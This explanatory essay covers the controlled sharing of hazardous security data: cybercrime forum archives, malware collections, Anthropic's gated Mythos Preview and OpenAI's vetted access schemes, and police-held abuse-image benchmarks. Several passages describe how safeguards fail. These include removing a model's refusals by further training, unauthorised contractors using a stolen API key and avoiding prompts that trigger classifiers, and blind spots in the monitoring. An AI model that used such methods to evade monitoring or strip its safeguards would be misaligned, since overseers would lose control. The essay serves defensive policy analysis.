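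Some licensees request more data than they use. Researchers had made 84 requests for a collection of cybercrime chat messages, but Pankow and colleagues found only five publications based on it. The email collections had 76 requests and two publications. Part of the gap comes from unfinished projects and student theses, and part from researchers who request several datasets because they don't know what each one contains. Better descriptions on the website would therefore make it easier to choose a dataset and improve security by reducing the number of unused copies.

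### Whether anyone has broken the agreement

Mischinger and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no violation of the CrimeBB agreements in the eight years since the dataset's release. One of them helped to create CrimeBB, so he would probably hear of a breach, but he is not a neutral witness. The Centre publishes no register of breaches that outsiders could check. The ten-year review set out to study uptake, research results, obstacles for users and future plans, but not misuse.

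Licensees are supposed to report their publications to the Centre, but for their review Pankow and colleagues had to search Google Scholar for papers that mentioned it, and they still expected to have missed some. When they emailed 452 people who had signed agreements, 74 messages were undeliverable, probably because junior researchers change universities often. The Centre had therefore lost its listed contact for about one signatory in six, and it is unlikely to know what happened to all of their copies of the data.

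So the clean record is weaker evidence than it first appears. If each of the 473 recipients had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the data on, the formula in the last section would give a 38% chance of at least one leak. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real chance.

Low demand may protect CrimeBB better than the contract does. Anyone can read most of its forums by opening an account, so a criminal gains little from a stolen archive. Mischinger and colleagues argue similarly that criminals already belong to communities like XIN or can find the same knowledge elsewhere, while scholars struggle to get in. This is true of XIN's members, but the forum charges a fee or requires an invitation to keep novices out, and a leaked copy would give those novices 20 years of discussion for free. The barriers that make XIN worth studying are therefore also a reason to guard its archive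 more carefully than CrimeBB.

### VeriDark and the risk of unmasking people

Manolache, Brad and colleagues (2022), in *VeriDark*, prepared dark-web text for the narrower purpose of training models to tell whether two posts have the same author. Police could use such a model to recognise a drug dealer who has moved to a new market under a new name. The team assembled about 5.4 million pairs of posts by some 60,000 authors, taken from the forums of two defunct drug markets, Silk Road and Agora, and from a Reddit forum about such markets.

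Before pairing the posts, the team removed all signatures, keys and messages made with PGP, an encryption program, because these could reveal who a user was. They described the finished datasets as publicly available and set up a public leaderboard. Cambridge instead leaves identifying details in place and controls who receives them. Neither approach is clearly better for privacy. Removing PGP keys protects people even if the file spreads, but a model can still use the remaining text to recognise someone's style.

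Restricting VeriDark would have kept little from a determined reader, because the team took the posts from archives that were already public. The team added the pairing of posts and the trained models, and these made a large difference. A model trained on VeriDark's data averaged 87.1 across four measures of accuracy on the combined test posts, compared with 68.0 for a model trained on fan fiction, the usual material for this kind of research.

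A smaller test comes closer to unmasking people. The model learns from what ten Reddit users wrote about drug markets, then has to recognise the same users in their posts on unrelated subjects, which might mention a home town or a job. Manolache and colleagues point out that journalists, whistleblowers and people under oppressive governments also rely on the dark web for anonymity, and the same technique could expose them. The capability harm here is a loss of privacy, possibly for people who never appeared in the training data.

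Cambridge's XIN agreement deals with part of this problem by forbidding attempts to identify forum members. But researchers have used CrimeBB to link several accounts to one person through shared email addresses, usernames and coding style. Linking two pseudonyms does not name anybody, but it can bring a researcher close to doing so. Whether a study of a criminal's career stops short of identifying the criminal depends largely on the researcher's restraint.

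### What the law says about holding such material

Collecting forum posts raises fewer legal problems than buying stolen data, according to *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence and Purchasing Data from Illicit Sources* (2020), the US Department of Justice's guidance for private security researchers. Reading and collecting posts without joining in carries little risk under federal criminal law, provided that the researcher did not gain access with stolen credentials or by exploiting a flaw. Asking members questions is riskier, because a question can look like a request to commit a crime. If a company buys back its own stolen records and finds other people's among them, the department advises it to set those aside unread and contact the police or the owner.

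Mischinger and colleagues took the safer approach of reading the forum through an existing account and never posting, even though this excluded an area open only to members whom others had vouched for.

In Britain, section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 also makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain, disclose or retain personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. The Act provides defences for preventing or detecting crime and for acting in the public interest. A forum archive may well raise this issue, because posts can contain stolen customer lists. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, also counts allegations of crime as criminal offence data. Anyone who processes such data needs a specific legal basis, which research can provide if there are suitable safeguards.

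A custodian's legal protection doesn't always extend to the people it shares data with. The Centre can lawfully monitor traffic entering the University of Cambridge's network because it works with the staff who keep that network secure. Clayton explained that this defence against a charge of wiretapping cannot cover third parties. The Centre therefore keeps the raw traffic to itself and shares only extracts, such as records of machines scanning for devices to attack. Wilson and colleagues add that downloading terrorist material can itself be a crime, so researchers need their institution's protection before they start.

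Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used in a computer crime, so a malware supplier's belief about the recipient matters. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider factors including whether the program was developed solely for crime and whether it has widespread legitimate uses. Both would count against the supplier of most malware. A custodian that has checked that a recipient is a university laboratory can explain why it did not expect criminal use, which is a practical reason for vetting even when the check is easy to cheat.

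### Four ways to share malware

The most open of the large malware collections came from the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) describes labels and numerical features for nearly 20 million Windows files, classifiers trained on them, and about 10 million of the malicious programs themselves. The companies disarmed each program by setting two fields in its header to zero, so that Windows will not run it. Anyone can download the collection without applying.

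EMBER2024 is a more cautious release that leaves out the original files. Nobody can turn its numerical features back into a working program, but a researcher who wants to try a new kind of feature has to get the files from VirusTotal.

AndroZoo, at the University of Luxembourg, holds millions of Android apps, most of them harmless. Researchers apply for access and receive a key that they must use for every download. The university can therefore see which apps were downloaded with each key and can cancel a key, but it has no control over apps that have already been downloaded.

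The Android Malware Genome Project began with Zhou and Jiang's *Dissecting Android Malware* (2012), which analysed more than 1,200 malicious apps. The project shared the apps with researchers who could verify their identity, but stopped in December 2015 because its resources were limited and the students who had worked on it had graduated.

| Collection | What is released | Who can get it | State of the malware |
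|---|---|---|---|
| SOREL-20M | Labels, features, trained classifiers and about 10 million malicious programs | Anyone | Disarmed |
| EMBER2024 | Labels, features and digital fingerprints | Anyone | Not included; available through VirusTotal |
| AndroZoo | Harmless and malicious apps | Approved researchers with a key | Intact |
| Malware Genome Project | More than 1,200 malicious apps | Approved researchers, until 2015 | Intact |

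None of the four publishes a record of breaches or misuse. Such a record would be hard to compile for SOREL-20M because people can download its files without identifying themselves.

When the Genome Project stopped sharing its apps, its vetting ended, but copies stayed in circulation because another research team had already included them in Drebin, a larger collection released in 2014. AZSecure, an archive of hacker forums that included their source code, has also closed, and Mischinger and colleagues report that researchers can no longer get its data. Someone has to review applications for gated access for as long as the data are useful, and research grants rarely last that long. In its anniversary post, *A decade of data sharing* (2025), the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre said it was seeking long-term funding for its infrastructure.

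### The argument for releasing disarmed malware

Sophos defended the release of SOREL-20M when it announced the collection in December 2020. Its reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Attackers can already get malware from other sources, more quickly and cheaply than from a research collection.
2. The released programs had been circulating for some time. Most antivirus products should recognise them, and the servers that they contact have probably gone.
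3. The programs are disarmed, so it takes knowledge and time to make one run.
4. An attacker with that knowledge has better options than repairing an old program.
5. Defenders outside the large security companies lack big, well-labelled collections, so they gain much more than attackers do.

The third step, disarming the files, is the weakest. Changing two header fields protects researchers from accidents, such as a student double-clicking on a file, but does little to stop an attacker. Anyone who understands the file format can undo the change, and a short script could do so for the whole collection. In 2020 this took someone who could write the script, but now a coding model can write it.

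The argument can still hold without that step, because it depends mostly on the first two. Those are convincing for any single program, since an old and widely detected virus is of little use to a criminal, but less convincing for the collection as a whole. Ten million labelled programs in one place are harder to find elsewhere than any one of them. The scale that makes SOREL-20M useful to defenders also lets someone study which techniques antivirus products miss or train a model to imitate them.

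A smaller objection is that attackers could practise evading the trained classifiers, although the same methods would not necessarily work on the companies' commercial products, which are different. Another is that some malware was written to attack a particular organisation and so contains information about it, such as a password or the name of an internal server, which remains readable after the program is disarmed.

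On balance, the release seems justified because the programs were old, independent researchers benefited, and criminals had easier sources. The same reasoning would not support publishing new malware that antivirus products miss, such as the EMBER2024 files that no product on VirusTotal initially detected.

### When the product is a language model

A generative model weakens the same part of the argument. An old program doesn't change, so antivirus companies can add it to their lists. A model trained on such programs could write new, unlisted ones, adapt them to a target and explain to a beginner how to use them. A model also has no equivalent of the two header fields. Developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing.

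Cisco, the American networking company, has released the weights of Foundation-Sec-8B, a language model for cybersecurity defenders. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik et al., 2025) describes how the team further trained one of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion parameters, on about 5 billion tokens of cybersecurity text. Their software collected pages from the public web, kept the relevant ones, and removed duplicates and poor-quality text. On some security tests, Foundation-Sec-8B matched a Llama model almost nine times its size.

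Cisco put the model's weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download. On the accompanying page, it rules out using the model to write malware or phishing messages or to plan attacks on particular organisations. Cisco later released a version that follows instructions. It recommends running that version with a separate safety filter and human oversight, but a criminal can run it without the filter.

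Cisco's open release is easier to defend because the model was trained on public web pages, so it puts no gated archive at risk. A small model trained on a lot of security text is also not necessarily good at breaking into computers. The tests that Kassianik and colleagues emphasise mostly measure knowledge, such as matching a description of an attack to the right category, and are weak evidence of how much the model would help an attacker. Releasing a similar model trained on CrimeBB would be harder to justify, since it might reproduce people's personal details as well as criminal methods, and the Centre's licence could forbid its publication.

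### Leaving the material out

Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, but a model may still learn much of the same ability from the rest of the data. Suppose a developer's old model scores 30% on a hacking test. Its new model would score 90% if trained on all the data, but scores 80% when the developer removes material about cyberattacks.

The removal in this example doubles the share of the test that the model fails, from 10% to 20%. But most of the new ability remains, because the score still rises by 50 points from one model to the next instead of 60. A real model could behave this way because much of hacking is ordinary programming and problem-solving, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for everything else. Some relevant text might also get past the filter.

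A hacking score alone would not measure what defenders lost. Testing a company's network for weaknesses takes many of the same skills as breaking into it, so the removal might make the model worse at such testing too. A separate test of defensive tasks, with and without the removal, would help settle whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

Anyone who can download a model can also train it further on material its developers left out. Researchers did this with the genome model Evo 2, using viral genomes that its developers had excluded. For a hacking model, forum archives and malware collections would be an obvious source. Controlling access to these collections therefore matters more as developers exclude such material from their models.

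## Claude Mythos Preview: hosted access for selected defenders

Anthropic, an American AI company, decided in early 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at breaking into software for general release, so it offered accounts to organisations that maintain important systems. Nothing public suggests that the model was built from criminal data, but its release is a useful comparison because it tested giving only vetted defenders hosted access to a hazardous capability. Unlike S2W and the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, Anthropic could watch how people used what it shared and cut them off. A group of outsiders still got in on the day of the announcement.

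### Where the hacking skill came from

Anthropic's system card for the model, a long document about its abilities and risks, describes the training data only in general terms. The data were a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The company's web crawler doesn't enter pages that require a login, so it would have missed many forums like those Cambridge archives. But Anthropic doesn't itemise the private datasets, so outsiders can't rule out that some contained criminal material.

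Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes the model's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. This is plausible, because finding a flaw in a program mostly takes a close understanding of how the program works. If this explanation is right, a developer can end up with a hazardous model without collecting any hazardous data.

Before the launch, the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run that line five million times without catching the flaw.

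The model scored 83% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known software flaws from brief descriptions. Anthropic's next-best model scored 67%. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed to complete a similar attack on simulated industrial equipment. The simulated networks lacked many ordinary defences, so these results don't show that the model could break into a well-guarded organisation.

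### Who Anthropic admitted, and on what terms

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Its 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to Claude Mythos Preview.

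The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic expected them to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code, and to run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to show how a real attacker might get in. It offered up to $100 million in credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generated. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it learned, and asked partners to share what they could with each other.

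The announcement did not mention logging, but Anthropic described its monitoring in the system card. Classifiers would watch for three kinds of request:

- prohibited uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm
- high-risk uses that defenders sometimes need, such as developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw)
- common uses with some potential for harm, such as looking for vulnerabilities

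Anthropic planned to block the first kind in its general-release models, and the second in many or most cases. For Glasswing partners, the monitoring raised alerts but blocked nothing. There was a good reason for this, since defenders often need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. But it meant that the monitoring could only alert Anthropic to misuse, and someone there then had to act on it.

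Anthropic adopted a firmer rule on records in June, when it released the model's successors. It now keeps data from customers' use of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even if a business had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. It then deletes the data automatically unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. A log that reviewers cannot alter records each time staff view the data. Anthropic says the rule also applies on other companies' cloud platforms. Thirty days of records let an investigator look back after a tip, and may reveal an attack split into many harmless-looking requests.

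### The outsiders who got in on the first day

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since 7 April. It cited an unnamed source and documents that the reporters had seen. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story.

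Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where Anthropic kept the model. It based the guess on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

The group reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. According to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, its members wanted to play with something new and thought hacking tasks might alert Anthropic.

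At first, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment.

Anthropic disclosed more in its second Risk Report, a 186-page assessment of the dangers its models pose, which ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) dates to 14 August. The company had received an outside tip in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It investigated and traced the access to several contractors who worked for its data-labelling suppliers. They had obtained an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model, through a security flaw. They used it to reach models that their work did not require, including Mythos Preview,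 and the route stayed open for several weeks.

This is very probably the episode that Bloomberg reported, since the month and the model match and both accounts involve a vendor. Bloomberg's source described one contractor among a group of forum users, while Anthropic describes several contractors. Bloomberg's story appeared only two weeks after the announcement, so "several weeks" suggests that the route either existed before the launch or stayed open for some time after the story. The claim that the users avoided hacking comes from Bloomberg's unnamed source.

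David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak had been bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was how easily this group had got in. He was right that a long list of users is hard to protect, but according to Anthropic, these contractors worked for its own suppliers. The vetting of Glasswing partners did not cover them.

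Anthropic had overlooked those suppliers in its first Risk Report, in February, which it now admits "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", The Next Web reported. Contractors had held 133 million chats on those platforms without the filters that Anthropic uses against bioweapons requests.

The monitoring was also poorly suited to catching this group. The classifiers detected dangerous requests, so people who kept to harmless subjects would not have set them off. Olejnik, a security researcher quoted by techyes, said Anthropic should have been able to spot the intruders because it can log and track use of its models. That seems right, since a labelling vendor's staff using a model they aren't assigned to work on is suspicious whatever they ask it. Anthropic apparently wasn't checking for that, and learned of the problem from outside.

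Hosting did limit the damage, because once Anthropic cut off access, the users had only the answers they had already received. Meta could not cut off access to LLaMA after someone posted its weights online.

### Wider access and stricter accounts

Anthropic kept adding users after the incident. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the roughly 50 original partners once they had met Anthropic's security requirements. The new organisations were based in more than 15 countries, and many supplied power, water, healthcare or communications. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

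That month Anthropic also released a successor in two forms. It made Fable 5 available to the public with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and at first only a small number of trusted partners could use it.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company had to comply by switching off both models for every customer. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards, but the government's letter contained no details. The order did not affect Mythos Preview.

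Access later returned, and ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes Anthropic widening the use of Mythos 5 among defenders in August. But the suspension showed that a provider who can cut off a criminal immediately can also cut off every defender, so a hospital or power company that relies on a hosted model needs a backup plan. Defenders who hold a copy of a model's weights can't be cut off this way.

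On 6 October Anthropic made Project Glasswing part of a larger scheme with three levels of access, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Existing Glasswing members moved to the highest level, Specialized Access, which is meant for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for that level.

Some of the new rules would make the April incident harder to repeat, although Anthropic doesn't present them as a response to it. Defense Access, the lowest level, requires organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days, which shortens the time a stolen key is useful. From 15 December 2026, it will no longer allow long-lived keys. The higher levels also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls. An organisation can give Red Team Access, the middle level, to at most 75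 people and Specialized Access to at most 25. These limits are a large change if Lindner's estimate of thousands of users was close.

But they apply only to customers. The contractors in April got access through Anthropic's suppliers, so the company also has to limit which models a supplier's staff can use.

### How OpenAI checks defenders

OpenAI started its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing, according to The Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber, Gates Its Most Capable Security Model* (2026). OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak Access. It first offered verified users ordinary models that refused fewer of their requests, whereas Anthropic started by offering a separate model to a short list of institutions. By the end of the year, both companies had tiered access.

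| Level | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, code review |
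| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised tests, controlled vulnerability research |

Both companies check identity much more thoroughly than S2W did with its institutional email addresses. An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a physical passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI also checks a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September it has required individual members to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. OpenAI returns members who don't use a passkey of this kind to the ordinary level of access.

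For its riskier levels, Anthropic also asks for evidence of competence. A penetration-testing firm can submit a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can show that it has been registered for a year, that at least two of its testers hold professional certificates, and that it has done recent work for a client. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* also asks applicants for professional details, but says such measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

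Approved users may still meet refusals. OpenAI leaves the relaxed setting off until an administrator enables it for chosen staff or projects, and in its Codex app the user also has to turn it on for a request. This is sensible, because an employee using the model to write a spreadsheet formula does not need weaker safeguards. Members of Daybreak Blue still get the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and would need Daybreak Red to have them relaxed. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval.

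A user who thinks OpenAI has wrongly blocked a defensive request can send its support staff the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. An applicant rejected by Anthropic can keep using the public models and apply again after seven days. Neither company's guidance offers an independent appeal. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. That lets it act quickly against an attacker, but an honest tester whose work looks like an attack has little protection against a mistake.

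The companies differed more over monitoring. In August OpenAI was testing a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends the company a narrow safety signal, without requiring it to keep the customer's data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule. OpenAI's approach suits a bank or government agency that doesn't want a supplier to hold descriptions of its unfixed flaws. But the signal covers only what its designers thought to look for, whereas investigators can search stored records for other things after an incident.

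The difference has since narrowed. Anthropic exempts some organisations from retention and is preparing a system that will let others keep the records in cloud storage they control.

### Resold access

Vetting relies on the person who passed the checks being the one who uses the model. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

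That finding concerns model access in general, so it doesn't show that anyone has resold an account with Mythos or Daybreak privileges. But such an account would be worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one. UK Biobank faced a similar problem when outsiders borrowed approved researchers' accounts.

Both companies forbid resale. OpenAI also bans members from passing on requests for customers or building Daybreak into a product. Anthropic lets a security firm serve clients after a separate approval. Under its managed-service option, the firm's own staff must operate the model, and clients may see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic can remove a member who serves customers without approval.

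A contract will not stop a reseller who expects to go unnoticed. Identity checks offer limited protection because the reseller can pass them honestly, log in with the passkey and forward other people's requests, which all appear to come from an approved user. The provider has to notice that the account has more activity than one team would generate, or that the requests concern companies the user has no authority to test. The second sign is difficult to check because a penetration tester may have a new client every week.

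### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft has offered vetted security companies a similar bargain since 2008 through the Microsoft Active Protections Program. It gives them technical details of flaws in its products shortly before it publishes the patches, and in return they sign a non-disclosure agreement. Criminals study each patch to work out what it fixes, so the companies use the early notice to prepare their own products to recognise attacks. If a company leaks the details, attackers can learn about the flaws before the patches are available.

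In March 2012, Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, a feature for controlling a Windows computer from elsewhere, and within days code that could trigger it appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who had discovered the flaw, recognised data from his report in the code. Microsoft acknowledged that the code seemed to match what it had given to members. In May it expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security company, from the programme, saying the company had broken its non-disclosure agreement.

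The evidence about a suspected leak in 2025 is much weaker. That May, a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft told members of the programme about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a member. Microsoft issued patches on 8 July, but said attackers had begun trying to exploit the flaws as early as 7 July. The first patches were incomplete, and hackers later broke into hundreds of organisations. Microsoft attributed attacks to three groups based in China and linked two of them to the Chinese state.

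Childs thought a leak from the programme was the most likely explanation, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating this. The dates are consistent with a leak, but also with attackers finding the flaws themselves or learning about the contest entry in some other way. Microsoft did not name a culprit when it changed the programme's rules in the summer of 2025, although it had publicly identified the company responsible for a leak in 2012.

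Under the new rules, which Bloomberg reported in August 2025, member companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government no longer receive code that demonstrates a flaw. They get a general written description instead, and only when the patch comes out. China has had such a law since 2021, with a 48-hour deadline. Vetting can't prevent this disclosure, because even an honest company may be legally required to pass on what it learns.

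Project Glasswing creates secrets of the same kind. By 22 May the partners and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). A list of those still unpatched would be valuable to an attacker who had never used the model. For many flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it had found without revealing the flaw early. Anthropic can't make its partners equally careful with their own findings.

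Tracing a leak may also be harder than it was in 2012, when the leaked code contained one man's recognisable work. If a model's description of a flaw turned up on a criminal forum, Anthropic would need stored answers to compare it with, which is another reason to keep records.

### Whether large firms get the advantage

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent the two months after Glasswing began lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. As the headline suggests, the two companies were deciding which defenders could use the strongest tools. Most of Glasswing's named launch partners were already among the world's richest technology companies. Some sell security products, so early access could also help them against smaller competitors. Lindner warned that small companies would struggle most to keep up with AI-assisted attacks.

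Anthropic says it chose partners by how many people depend on their software. For most of the organisations that joined in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Small businesses that never use the model still benefit when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes software they rely on. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at the launch, and in August it announced a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers.

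This is a good reason to start with large suppliers, but doing so does little for a small organisation whose weak point is a program it wrote itself or a badly configured server. Anthropic accepted in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. It said it could not yet release them generally because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so an organisation that waited too long might be attacked with such a model before it could use one for defence.

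The October scheme addresses part of the complaint. An independent researcher or the maintainer of a small open-source project can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. OpenAI accepts individuals for Daybreak Blue and says that buying its services doesn't guarantee approval. Large companies still have an advantage in getting access for more offensive work, because Anthropic asks in-house teams for evidence they are more likely to have, such as a security certificate or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. Because of high demand, Anthropic was taking longer than its two-week target to review Red Team applications.

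Access is also less useful to an organisation that can't act on the results. Anthropic found that the slow part of the work is now checking, reporting and patching flaws. A large company can assign engineers to several hundred findings, but a volunteer who maintains a program may fall further behind with every report.

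## Child abuse imagery: sending the code to the police

Researchers who want to test a detector on the Brazilian Federal Police's collection of child sexual abuse images send the police a program. Officers run it and return only the results. This gives outsiders less access than Anthropic did when it let selected defenders use a model that stayed on Anthropic's own computers.

### Why researchers cannot share the images

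Making, possessing or distributing child abuse images is a crime in many countries, according to *CSA-Graphs* (Caetano, Laranjeira and colleagues, 2026). A laboratory that posted a dataset of them could be committing an offence, and so could everyone who downloaded it. *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) notes that circulating the images also harms the victims again. It exposes a record of their abuse to more strangers.

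Ordinary dataset sharing has already spread such images by accident. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images scraped from the internet to train nudity detectors, could be downloaded by anyone from June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later found more than 120 images of identified or known victims in it, according to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*. More than 250 academic works had cited or used the collection, so some researchers had probably held illegal images without knowing.

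*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that some legal definitions of abuse material include fully synthetic pictures. British law already bans AI-generated abuse images, so a laboratory in Britain can't get round the law by generating its own training set.

Organisations can more safely share hashes, digital fingerprints of known images. In 2024 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for reports of abuse, shared nearly 10 million of them with dozens of technology companies. But a hash can only match an image that someone has already found and reported. Simple hashes also stop matching if an offender alters the file slightly. Newer kinds tolerate small changes, but Coelho and colleagues cite research in which attackers fooled one, Apple's NeuralHash, and recovered some details of images from the hashes. Finding new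 images requires a classifier, and its developers need to know how well it works on real abuse images.

### What the police hold and what they return

The Brazilian benchmark is the Region-Based Annotated Child Pornography Dataset (RCPD). Academics and the Federal Police introduced it in *A Benchmark Methodology for Child Pornography Detection* because legal restrictions had left researchers with no common dataset for comparing their methods. It has 2,138 images, of which 836 show child sexual abuse. The others include adult pornography and harmless pictures, and about 500 contain no people, which helps measure false alarms.

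Police forensic specialists drew boxes around people, faces and unclothed parts of the body, and recorded each person's apparent age and gender and the degree of nudity or sexual activity. Researchers use these labels to classify whole images, which the specialists did not do. They count an image as abuse if it shows nudity or sexual activity and a child who appears to be 13 or younger. The benchmark is therefore of little use for measuring how well a detector recognises the abuse of older teenagers, although the usual international definition of a child is anyone under 18.

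A test on RCPD goes through four steps:

1. The researchers build and debug their model on lawful data.
2. They send the code or a ready-to-run model to the police.
3. Authorised staff run it on police computers.
4. The police return the experimental results, such as accuracy scores and tables of which categories the model confused.

The results still need to be checked, because a program that can read the images could in principle copy parts of them into its output. A file of trained weights could hold much more copied material than a short table of scores. Caetano and colleagues don't describe how the police inspect submitted programs or returned files.

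### A test of whether rooms reveal abuse

Coelho and colleagues used the arrangement to test whether a model could help investigators by recognising rooms. Their conversations with police and earlier interviews with investigators had suggested that nudity alone is a poor sign of abuse and that the surroundings can offer clues. Abuse images rarely show public places, so the team focused on indoor scenes.

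They call room recognition a proxy task, meaning a related problem for which lawful data exist. The test data came from *Places8* (2024), a public set of photographs in eight indoor categories chosen after discussions with the police. It separates "child's room" from "bedroom" because the difference matters in investigations. For training, the team assembled a second set, Places600, with 600 photographs in each of 268 other scene categories.

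The method, few-shot learning, needs only a few labelled examples of each category. The model turns each image into a list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to images of the same kind of place. To classify a new image, it compares the image's list with those of five labelled examples per category and picks the closest category. This step does not change the model's weights, so officers could supply real images as examples without training the model on them.

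The team compared eleven few-shot methods on public photographs and sent the best one to the police. An officer labelled the rooms in 374 images picked at random from an internal collection of 4,592, but these covered only six of the eight room categories. The model also had to sort the whole collection by content and separate abuse images from other images in RCPD.

| Task | Images | Source of the examples | Accuracy |
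|---|---|---|---|
| Name the room, public photographs | Places8 test set | Public photographs | 73.5% |
| Name the room, police images | 374 | Police images | 63.4% |
| Name the room, police images | 374 | Public photographs | 43.4% |
| Sort by content into six categories | 4,592 | Police images | 50.8% |
| Separate abuse from other images | RCPD | Police images | 65.4% |

The second and third rows show that the model did much worse when its examples came from public photographs, so rooms in abuse images must look different from those in the public set. An earlier model, described in *Leveraging self-supervised learning for scene classification in child sexual abuse imagery*, had the same difficulty. It named the right room 71.6% of the time on public photographs, but only 36.7% of the time on police images. Officers told Coelho and colleagues that bedrooms in the public photographs looked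 like those in magazines.

The model was also weak at recognising abuse itself. It often confused confirmed abuse, suspected abuse and adult pornography, which were three of the six content categories. When the team merged confirmed and suspected abuse into one category and everything else into another, accuracy was 53.4%. The RCPD result was better, but guessing would have scored 50% on either test.

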